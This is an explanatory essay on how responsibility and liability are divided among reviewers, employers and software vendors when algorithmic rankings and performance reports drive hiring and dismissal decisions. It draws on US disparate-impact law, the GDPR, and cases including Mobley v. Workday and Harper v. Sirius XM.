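# Who answers when people act on algorithmic rankings and performance reports in employment decisions

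## How machine rankings and reports reach a human decision

Many employers use software to help them decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. In hiring, the software produces a ranking, which can be a score, an ordered list or a shortlist of candidates. For existing staff, it produces a performance report, a machine-generated account or score of a person's work, conduct or productivity. Someone then looks at the output and decides, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. If the decision is wrong or unfair, the person who made it (the reviewer), the employer, or the vendor that built or supplied the software could be blamed or have to pay. Lawyers and theorists disagree about how to divide responsibility among them.

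Such software is common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed employers about algorithmic management, which its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers used to do. The survey reached more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one such tool, as did 76% to 81% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. These percentages include tools that give instructions or monitor work as well as tools that evaluate it, so 90% is not the share of firms that discipline people based on a score. Evaluation tools were highly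 prevalent only in the United States, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*. Managers in the survey thought the tools improved their decisions, but unclear accountability was among their concerns.

### From a job description to a hire

Hiring normally runs through job design, sourcing (finding candidates), screening, interviews and an offer. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) describes how software now enters each stage. Between September and December 2025, the researchers interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI. They found 19 of them by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn. Such a sample is good evidence of how the tools enter recruiters' work, but it can't reliably show how often they do.

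First, a hiring manager, the person who will supervise the new employee, typically defines what the job involves, and a recruiter turns this into a description and a scheme for judging applicants. One director of recruitment in the study had Google's Gemini transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager, sort it into themes, and write the interview questions and the scoring rubric, including the weight of each item. The director edited the results very little. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes hiring criteria in this way.

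Next come the data and the scoring. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, write the sequence as a chain:

q → q̂ → R → F → L

Here q is the employer's request, and q̂ is the structured list of requirements that a person or program derives from it. R is the pool of candidates that the software retrieves, up to a fixed maximum. F is the part of R that passes hard filters such as a required work permit, and L is the shortlist made by ranking F. People judge individual cases and act on them only after L is produced. Because F contains only people from R, and L only people from F, a qualified person left out of R cannot reach the shortlist, however careful the later steps are. Zhao and Wei illustrate the danger with a hypothetical search for a senior engineer, in which a location preference becomes an exclusion, a rare job title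 keeps a good applicant out of the pool, or the system treats a missing answer about work authorisation as a "no".

Different people control different parts of this process. The vendor designs the algorithm. The employer picks the vendor and configures the product, but usually cannot inspect its inner workings (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*). Sometimes the recruiter generates the score. A junior participant in the interviews by Surati and colleagues used ChatGPT, rather than a specialised hiring product, to get a percentage match between each résumé and the job description.

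The ranked list then needs a cutoff. The employer may set a minimum score, the product may come with a default, or the recruiter may read from the top until time runs out. One senior recruiter described an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants by itself, and said she could "almost blindly" move those people on to an interview. Another recruiter used a tool as a first filter and saw no need to double-check whom it had removed. Both habits fit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and check it less than one should. The first recruiter still felt in control because she believed the bot did only what she told it to do.

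The hiring manager usually makes the final choice, but from material that others have prepared. Several recruiters passed AI summaries of interviews straight into the candidate's file, and one said people very rarely looked at the full transcripts. For each system they review, Zhao and Wei therefore record what the software may do, such as contacting a candidate or running an interview, separately from who has the authority to hire or reject. A person can keep that authority while the software does nearly everything before the decision.

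In Case A, a hypothetical, a company has three openings and receives 500 applications. A vendor's software scores and ranks all 500. The recruiter opens the top 40. Twelve of those applicants get interviews, and the hiring manager hires three. Nobody has read the other 460 applications. It is hard to say who rejected them, because the software just ranked them lower and the recruiter stopped reading after 40, a cut-off that may never have been a policy.

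### From monitoring to a sanction

Performance management starts with data about current workers. Algorithmic management is used well beyond the delivery and ride-hailing apps with which it is strongly associated, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) examines its use across European workplaces generally. Firms divide the tasks differently, but a typical sequence looks like this.

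Senior or operations managers decide what to record, such as items scanned, calls answered, time logged in, or a vehicle's location. They also set the standard the software will compare each worker against, such as a number of items per hour. The vendor's program turns the records into a score and raises a flag when the score falls below a threshold that the employer chose or that came with the product. The flag and the score go into a report for a line manager.

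The line manager has the widest choice at this point and can ignore the report, ask the worker about it, give a warning or propose dismissal. A proposal to dismiss normally goes to the personnel department, which looks at whether the firm has followed its own procedure and treated similar cases alike. Personnel staff may accept the figure in the report without checking it, because no one is explicitly assigned to do so. Someone with the necessary rank then signs the proposal.

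Case B, also hypothetical, follows this path. A warehouse expects workers to pick 100 items an hour, and its software flags anyone below 90. One worker picks 3,200 items in a 40-hour week but spends 8 of those hours unloading lorries on a supervisor's instructions. The software doesn't record the move, so it divides 3,200 by 40 and reports a rate of 80. Dividing by the 32 hours spent picking gives the correct rate of 100. The manager reads the report and dismisses the worker without asking about it. The personnel department finds the paperwork in order.

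### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Everyday speech uses these three words almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion about the subject comes from that.

Responsibility can be backward-looking or forward-looking. A person is responsible for an outcome in the backward-looking sense if others can fairly praise or blame them for their part in it. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty that someone assigns in advance, as when a firm makes one employee responsible for the accuracy of its productivity data. The manager in Case B can plausibly be blamed, since asking the worker one question would have exposed the error. If the firm never assigned anyone to check the data, somebody, probably more senior, is also to blame for that omission.

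Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. A manager whose decisions nobody reviews may be responsible for a bad dismissal without being accountable to anyone for it. Conversely, a personnel officer may have to explain the dismissal at an internal appeal and turn out to have done nothing wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to put something right, and it can exist without personal blame. Depending on the country and the contract, a court might order the warehouse to compensate the worker even if everyone involved had acted in good faith. A manager can also be to blame without the employer being liable.

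### The problem of many hands

In Case B, a supervisor moved the worker, someone failed to enter the move, and a designer let the program count unexplained time as picking time. An operations manager chose the threshold of 90. The line manager trusted the number, and the personnel officer trusted the line manager. Each of them could blame someone else and be partly right. This is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome and no one seems to answer for it.

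Hiring software adds to the number of parties involved in a decision, because employers often combine components from several suppliers. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a résumé parser, a program that extracts facts from a CV. It shows no bias when tested alone but contributes to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Suppose the parser leaves a field blank because an applicant has described a career break in an unusual way, and the ranking algorithm treats the blank as no experience. The cut-off would then remove everyone affected, most of them women, and neither supplier would see the problem by looking only at its own component.

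Vendors, employers, auditors and applicants also differ in what they control and what they know. Vendors control the design but know little about how their products perform at a given employer. Employers generally carry the legal risk, though how far it extends to vendors is in dispute, and they often receive a high-level summary when they need detailed documentation. Auditors have limited access to proprietary systems and training data, and applicants can complain but cannot see the scoring method.

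Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even if all parties cooperated fully, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. They base this on a literature review and a reading of three sets of rules, and did not examine a working hiring system. Their claim looks too strong for the important purpose of detecting gaps between groups. An employer that records who applied and who advanced can compare results for different groups without seeing any code, and can find out whether there is a gap and at which stage it appears. The employer may well need the vendor's help to trace the gap to a component.

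Nor does the difficulty of tracing responsibility mean that there is none. Several people can each be fully to blame for the same dismissal.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law recognizes disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by the unequal outcomes of a selection practice, without proof that anyone intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, to cover disparate impact. The power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

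Congress wrote a version of the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, sets out the test's three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

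How large must a gap be before it counts? Title VII gives no number. Federal agencies supplied one in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which they adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is a sign of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for the same thing. Suppose that the 500 applicants in Case A were 300 men and 200 women:

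| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application opened, out of all applicants | 30 of 300 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.50 |
| Interviewed, out of those opened | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Hired, out of all applicants | 2 of 300 (0.67%) | 1 of 200 (0.50%) | 0.75 |

The recruiter chose men and women for interview at equal rates. The whole gap arose earlier, when the software's ranking was cut off at 40 and women advanced at half the rate of men. With 14 women among the 40, the ratio would have been 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. The last row also falls below that threshold, but three hires are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the manager had hired two women and one man, the men's rate would have been a third of the women's. The result therefore depends on which stage is measured, and Sharma and Molamohammadi find the rules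 on automated hiring unclear about which stage that should be.

The Guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because liability for unequal numbers pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which had to choose between keeping the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and discarding them because of the racial gap. The same concern applies to Case A, where the quickest way to reach a ratio of 0.8 would be to move four women up the list because they are women. Under the opinion's approach, selection procedures would be presumed job related, and employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose process has an adverse impact is expected to validate it, which means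 producing evidence that connects the procedure to job performance.

Which standard applies matters a great deal when nobody at the company can explain a vendor's score. Burrows (2026) defends the stricter reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

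The EEOC now plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no report of one had appeared by early December. Withdrawal would not change the statute, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind the courts that would hear those claims.

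None of this helps the worker in Case B much. A single dismissal has no selection rate, and miscounting a week's work has a disparate impact only if the system miscounts some groups more than others.

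## The view that the employer should answer for the whole decision

Disparate-impact law requires the employer to answer for discriminatory results, and many employment lawyers think it should. On this view, a company that rejects or dismisses someone owes that person an answer for the whole decision, including any part that software or a supplier carried out. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, traces the principle to law older than any AI statute, under which an employer that buys its screening software is as responsible for discriminatory results as one that writes its own. The company may still discipline a careless recruiter or recover money from the vendor, but the applicant doesn't have to wait for it to do so.

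### The argument from control, benefit and prevention

The argument starts with the employer's control. The company in Case A chose to rank its applicants by software, picked the product, decided which vacancies to use it for, and let a recruiter stop after 40 of 500 applications. Even Sharma and Molamohammadi, who doubt that employers control much of what happens inside these systems, treat the choice between building and buying them as the employer's own.

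The company also gains by saving the cost of reading 460 applications, while the applicants bear the risk that the ranking is wrong. American judges have used similar reasoning to explain why organisations pay for harm their staff cause. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the drydock holding it, and the ship slid off its blocks. The government had to pay for the damage to the dock, even though the sailor was hardly serving its purposes. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. Bad rankings are characteristic of ranking people by software in much the same way.

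The next premise concerns prevention. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Supporters of employer responsibility think this is usually the employer, since it knows the job, holds the records of who advanced, and can change a cut-off the same day. This premise is the weakest because if the fault lies in a résumé parser, the vendor can repair it once for all its customers, which no single customer could do. Supporters reply that an employer facing liability will press its vendor for the repair, but this assumes that the vendor has a reason to comply.

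The last premise is that an employer cannot hand its duty not to discriminate to a supplier. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona offered its employees a retirement plan through private insurers it had selected. All of them used separate mortality tables for men and women, so a woman who had saved the same amount as a man got a smaller monthly pension. The state pointed out that no insurer offered anything else. The Court still held Arizona responsible, reasoning that an employer that cannot find a supplier willing to treat its staff lawfully must either provide the benefit itself or not provide it. *Norris* concerned open differences in treatment, so it doesn't settle what happens when a tool's bias is hidden, but its reasoning applies well to suppliers of ranking tools.

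Montgomery adds a practical reason for fixing responsibility in one place. An institution under pressure can blame the system or the employee who approved its output, and it will tend to choose whichever explanation harms it less. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline blamed the system. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for the wrong advice it had given a bereaved passenger. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

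### How Title VII reaches a company without a guilty individual

In *Griggs*, Duke Power used the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension, which it had bought from outside publishers that sold them to employers generally. No publisher was a defendant, and the Court did not need to find that any manager bore ill will toward Black workers. The Court wrote, in a passage the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, that Congress had aimed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

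A plaintiff claiming intentional discrimination must connect the decision to someone's motive, which a disparate impact claim does not require. Under the "cat's paw" doctrine, that motive can belong to a biased subordinate whose report leads an unbiased superior to act. But a ranking program has no motive, and the recruiter who follows it may have little or no discriminatory motive.

Disparate impact law requires the plaintiff to identify a particular employment practice. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), which concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that a racial imbalance between the cannery jobs and the better jobs elsewhere in the company was not enough. The workers had to isolate the hiring practice that caused it. Congress overturned another part of *Wards Cove* in 1991 but kept this requirement, with one exception. If a plaintiff shows that the elements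 of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the process as a single practice. The exception could matter a good deal for software that retrieves, filters and ranks in one pass.

The employer also cannot rely on a balanced final result to excuse an earlier stage of the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion failed a written exam at a much higher rate than white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court let those who had failed the exam sue over it. Rules written specifically for automated hiring may leave unclear which stage matters, but under Title VII an early barrier can be unlawful in itself.

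The women in Case A would therefore point to the ranking together with the cut-off at 40. Men advanced at a rate of 10% and women at 5%. Courts also ask whether chance could explain such a gap, and often look for a difference of at least about two standard deviations:

z = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ √(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/300 + 1/200)) = 2.02

The share of all applicants whose applications the recruiter opened is 0.08, and 0.92 is the remainder. The women's figure just reaches the usual threshold. With one more woman and one fewer man in the top 40, it would be 1.68 and their case would be much weaker. If the company ran five such searches with the same rates, the combined figure would be about 4.5. This kind of statistical proof favours plaintiffs who can combine results from many vacancies, which a single applicant can rarely do.

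If the women get past this step, the company must justify the ranking. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a publisher's reputation or promotional literature cannot replace validation, so the vendor's good name would not help the company much. Even with a proper validation study, the company would lose if the women showed that it had refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. The court does not have to decide whether the recruiter, the hiring manager or one of the vendor's engineers was at fault.

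This convenience comes with a smaller remedy. A plaintiff who wins on disparate impact alone can obtain back pay and an order to change the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which the 1991 Act reserves for intentional discrimination. Case A has only three vacancies, so there is little back pay to divide.

### The controller in European data protection law

European data protection law reaches a similar result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. If Case A happened in the European Union, the controller would be the company with three jobs to fill. The vendor would ordinarily be a processor, a business that handles data on the controller's instructions. It would also become a controller if it used the applications for its own purposes, such as developing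 new products.

A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of lawful processing, and it must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. A person who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the controller, which avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event. In the *juris* case (2024), a German legal publisher kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected, and it blamed an employee for not following instructions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid liability simply by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority.

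A few months earlier, in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice had held that authorities can fine a company for a data protection infringement without first attributing it to an identified person. A German court had referred the case after authorities fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, but the company can be at fault even if its management knew nothing about it.

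The GDPR applies to Case B, where disparate impact gives the worker little help. It requires personal data to be accurate. A report of 80 items an hour for someone who picked 100 is inaccurate, and the warehouse has to answer for it even if the vendor's program calculated the rate. But unequal outcomes for men and women do not by themselves infringe the GDPR, so applicants who complain of them need equality law.

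### Suits against employers over bought-in tools

The clearest American test of this view so far is *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*. Arshon Harper, a Black applicant for information technology jobs, sued the broadcaster in a federal court in Michigan on 4 August 2025. He did not sue iCIMS, the vendor whose software Sirius XM used to screen applicants. Harper had applied for about 150 positions and says the company rejected him for all of them, or all but one according to Workforce Bulletin's *Artificial Intelligence Bias*. He alleges that the software scored people on details that can stand in for race, such as school, home zip code and employment history, according to *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

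The complaint combines a disparate-impact claim with a claim of intentional discrimination under Title VII and Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute on race and contracts. The intentional claim is harder to prove, but Harper needs it for the compensatory and punitive damages he seeks. He also wants a class action and an order requiring Sirius XM to drop the tool or change it substantially.

Harper filed without a lawyer but had one by late September. The court docket on PacerMonitor, a site that tracks federal cases, shows that Sirius XM answered the complaint in January 2026 and asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the parties' written claims before they exchange evidence. Harper's lawyers attached three iCIMS documents about the product to their opposition, and both sides had finished their filings by 12 March. *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026), a commentary by another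 law firm, Metz Lewis, reports that in mid-August the case was still at an early stage and the court had made no findings of fact. *Harper* therefore shows that applicants now bring such claims against the employer, but not yet that they can win them.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed similar charges over an automated video interview that the software company Intuit used and HireVue supplied. The applicant, a deaf Indigenous woman, said that the interview lacked proper captions and that Intuit had refused her request for live captioning. Existing employees have also begun to sue. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports on plaintiffs who say that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, and that Meta then used the scores to decide whom to lay off. The judge let the layoffs go ahead but saw "serious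 questions" in the claims.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

While private plaintiffs were testing employer liability, the federal government was giving up much of its own enforcement. In May 2023 the EEOC told employers that they could be liable for a vendor's biased tool even if the vendor had assured them it was fair. It removed that guidance from its website in January 2025. In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and told the EEOC to review its pending investigations.

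Then, in September, the EEOC told staff in an internal memo to close by the end of that month every charge based solely on disparate impact, with limited exceptions, and to send the workers letters permitting them to sue, as Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported. A worker then has 90 days to go to court.

A delivery driver named Cross filed one of the closed charges. She had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas were so high that drivers had to go without bathroom breaks, which she said was harder on women. The EEOC's Denver office had been investigating since January 2024. Cross sued the agency for dropping the matter, and by late November 2025 Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* (2025) was describing a "win" for the EEOC. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth, considered a single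 plaintiff unlikely to change the agency's priorities in any case.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would also make private suits harder if courts adopted it. Plaintiffs would have to show from their first filing that the challenged practice itself caused the gap, and would need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. This would be hard for someone in Harper's position, who has seen the rejections but not the scores. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former agency leaders objects to the opinion's reasoning because it relies on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone in the New Haven firefighters' case and omits how the majority in that case reconciled the two halves of Title VII.

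The law on employer responsibility has changed less than the likelihood that anyone will enforce it. An EEOC investigator could ask a company for its applicant records at no cost to the applicant. A private plaintiff usually has to find a lawyer and survive a motion like Sirius XM's before seeing those records. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the reports that larger employers file on the race and sex of their workforce. Those reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so they could not have revealed the gap in Case A, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

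Illinois and California place responsibility mainly on the employer, whereas Colorado divides fault between developer and deployer. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to forbid employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

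### When the employer cannot see inside the tool

Sharma and Molamohammadi object that anti-discrimination law assumes an employer that controls the whole hiring process. Today's employer often uses a tool it did not develop, built on a model it did not train. They argue that making the employer liable creates gaps in accountability, because the party that has to answer lacks the information to do so. Hyman, in *As AI reshapes hiring, HR is left holding the risk*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of personnel departments, which answer for "systems they did not design and cannot fully control". Hyman runs a company that sells hiring software, and so has an interest in who is blamed.

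Defenders of employer responsibility reply that the employer accepted this ignorance when it bought the product. Before signing, it can ask how the vendor tested for bias and on whose data. Fisher Phillips advises employers to write nondiscrimination, data transparency, cooperation with audits and indemnification into the contract. An indemnity commits the vendor to covering the employer's losses, so the employer can answer to the applicant while the vendor pays. If no vendor will agree to acceptable terms, the employer can do without the tool, as the Supreme Court told Arizona to do without the insurers in *Norris*.

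The reply is convincing for a large employer, but a firm with 30 staff gets the vendor's standard contract, and refusing it means either going to a competitor with similar terms or reading 500 applications by hand. Contracts matter more in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under Title VII cannot make a union that shared in the discrimination pay part of what it owes. By the same reasoning, an employer whose vendor has not agreed to indemnify it would probably have to pay alone. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a controller that has paid full compensation can recover the processor's share.

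New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, places duties only on employers. They may not use an automated hiring tool without a yearly bias audit and a published summary, but vendors can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required report, and they treat this as a failure of rules aimed at companies without access to the system. The low figure is as much evidence of a narrow law and small fines as of vendors' secrecy, because an employer could decide for itself that its tool fell outside the law's definition, and a first violation cost at most $500.

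Although an algorithm's opacity may excuse an employer that cannot explain why women fell behind, it is a poor excuse for never counting who advanced, because the employer can do that without access to the code.

### Whether the employer will find out who erred

Another worry is that holding the organisation liable shields the people inside it from scrutiny. If the warehouse company in Case B pays the dismissed worker, nobody has to find out whose mistake it was. The company treats the payment as a routine expense, and the next worker sent to unload lorries gets the same report.

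The usual reply is that a company that has to pay compensation has a reason to find out what went wrong and is better able to do so than any outsider. It holds the logs and can question its own staff, change their duties or discipline them. The injured person gets compensation without having to work out how the company operates.

The strength of that reason depends on how much the company expects to lose. A company that sees a 1% chance of losing $200,000 has reason to spend up to $2,000 on preventing the loss, which won't pay for much of an investigation. Anything that makes a claim less likely lowers that amount, as the closing of EEOC charges presumably has. The potential liability from a tool that screens thousands of people a year can still justify serious checking. But a single dismissal like the one in Case B may never justify it, and the company may well settle without investigating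 what went wrong.

Liability can even discourage employers from checking their decisions for disparities. Evidence that women advanced at half the rate of men would help a future plaintiff, so a cautious employer may choose not to compare the rates, or may have its lawyers commission the analysis in the hope of keeping it confidential. This incentive depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Under Title VII, an employer that has measured nothing is fairly safe until a plaintiff establishes a gap, and only then must it justify the practice. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance from the start, so a lack of records counts against it.

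## The view that the software vendor should share responsibility

Supporters of this view argue that the vendor should answer for part of the result because it can repair the program that ranked the applicants. An employer can count who advanced and move a cut-off, but it usually can't repair the program. Supporters want an applicant to be able to hold each company to account for what it controlled, so the employer would not be excused. American law has begun to move in this direction through a federal lawsuit against the software company Workday, new rules in California, and a Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

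### Control, information and scale

The vendor decides what the program extracts from a résumé, how much weight each item gets, and when to change either. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that an employer has to accept whatever an update does to fairness. If women then fall behind, the employer can't tell whether the update or a different mix of applicants is the cause. A comparison the employer made before the update may no longer describe the program it uses.

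A vendor with many customers could also detect a gap that none of them could detect alone. In Case A, the gap in the company's figures was 2.02 standard deviations, which barely reached the usual statistical threshold. If the rates stay the same, that figure grows with the square root of the number of applications, so a vendor that pooled 100 such searches would get about 20. For now this advantage is partly theoretical. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may lack reliable data on applicants' sex and race, or have no legal right to use applicants' data to develop their models.

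The argument from scale applies to a vendor but not to a single employer, because a vendor's tool can shut the same applicant out of many jobs at once. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent screenings. Her chance of failing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten employers use one tool that treats her the same way every time, her chance of failing all ten rises to 80%, because a single result is repeated at each employer. No employer causes that exclusion alone or can see it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rule becomes a serious moral problem when it shuts the same people out of a large share of opportunities.

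Real tools are less uniform than this. One of Workday's features compares each résumé with a particular job posting, so the same person can do well for one job and badly for another. The argument applies best to errors that recur across a person's applications, such as a parser misreading a career break every time.

### The claims in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. He says he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Many rejections came almost immediately or in the middle of the night, according to the trade publication HR Dive, and he inferred that no person had made them. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, but did not sue any of the employers.

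Workday's defence has hardly changed since. Its customers decide whom to hire, it says, and they "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

Workday was never Mobley's prospective employer, and the federal discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, employment agencies and unions. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley tried again in February, arguing that Workday was an "indirect employer" or an employer's agent. The EEOC, which still pursued such cases at that time, filed a brief supporting him.

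### The July 2024 ruling on agents

The agent theory begins with the definition of "employer" in Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, which includes "any agent of" an employer, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) explains. Appeals courts have mostly read those words as making a company answer for its supervisors, without making the supervisors personally liable. But some have treated an outside organisation as an employer when the actual employer had given it some power over staff, as a federal appeals court did with a city's personnel board in *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984).

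On 12 July 2024 Judge Lin applied this idea to software. She ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them on to an interview. Her examples included a rejection email that reached Mobley at 1:55 a.m., according to the law firm O'Hagan's *Can AI Discriminate?*. She added that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

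Under the ruling, a software vendor becomes an employer's agent only if its software takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet is not its agent. Many products fall between these two cases, and the ruling doesn't define exactly when their vendors become agents.

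Judge Lin dismissed other parts of the case, including the claims of intentional discrimination and a claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law, according to the legal blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. The disparate-impact claims went forward. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would break the law, so she did not decide what Workday's software did to Mobley's applications.

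### The age-discrimination collective

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets people sue together if they are "similarly situated" and each of them opts in. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved such a group on 16 May 2025, in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The test at this step is close to plausibility, and passing it only means that possible members receive a notice inviting them to join.

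The group consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person belongs to it only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that the group had no members because the company recommends nobody. Judge Lin cited the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates the fit between an applicant and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person rated "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend. Workday also argued that employers switch its features on or off and give them different weight. She replied that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 can be answered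 once for the whole group, though Workday could later present evidence that its AI does not work uniformly.

Members need not have been qualified for the jobs, at least if they want only an order stopping the practice. Their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. This reasoning does not extend to damages, because an unqualified applicant may have lost nothing.

Workday said that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join the lawsuit. Judge Lin did not consider the alleged scale of the discrimination a reason to notify fewer people.

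### The 2026 rulings and the pending motions

Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. An order of 6 March 2026 dealt with Workday's attempt to remove parts of the new complaint. The order attracted a good deal of commentary, but the employment lawyer Heather Bussing read it and summed up what the court had done as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*).

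An order of 29 May might matter more for the argument about information. The plaintiffs had asked for the data from Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which made it privileged. A vendor can therefore tell the public, as Workday does, that it tests its products rigorously, while keeping the test data from the people suing it.

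On 22 June Judge Lin let the California claims proceed, although some of the plaintiffs live elsewhere. It was enough that they had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday also argued that an agent's liability should depend on whether its customers are liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected this argument too, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023). In *Raines*, a company that ran medical screenings for employers had asked applicants intrusive health questions. The California Supreme Court held that such a company can be directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf.

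The June ruling also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Judge Lin removed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

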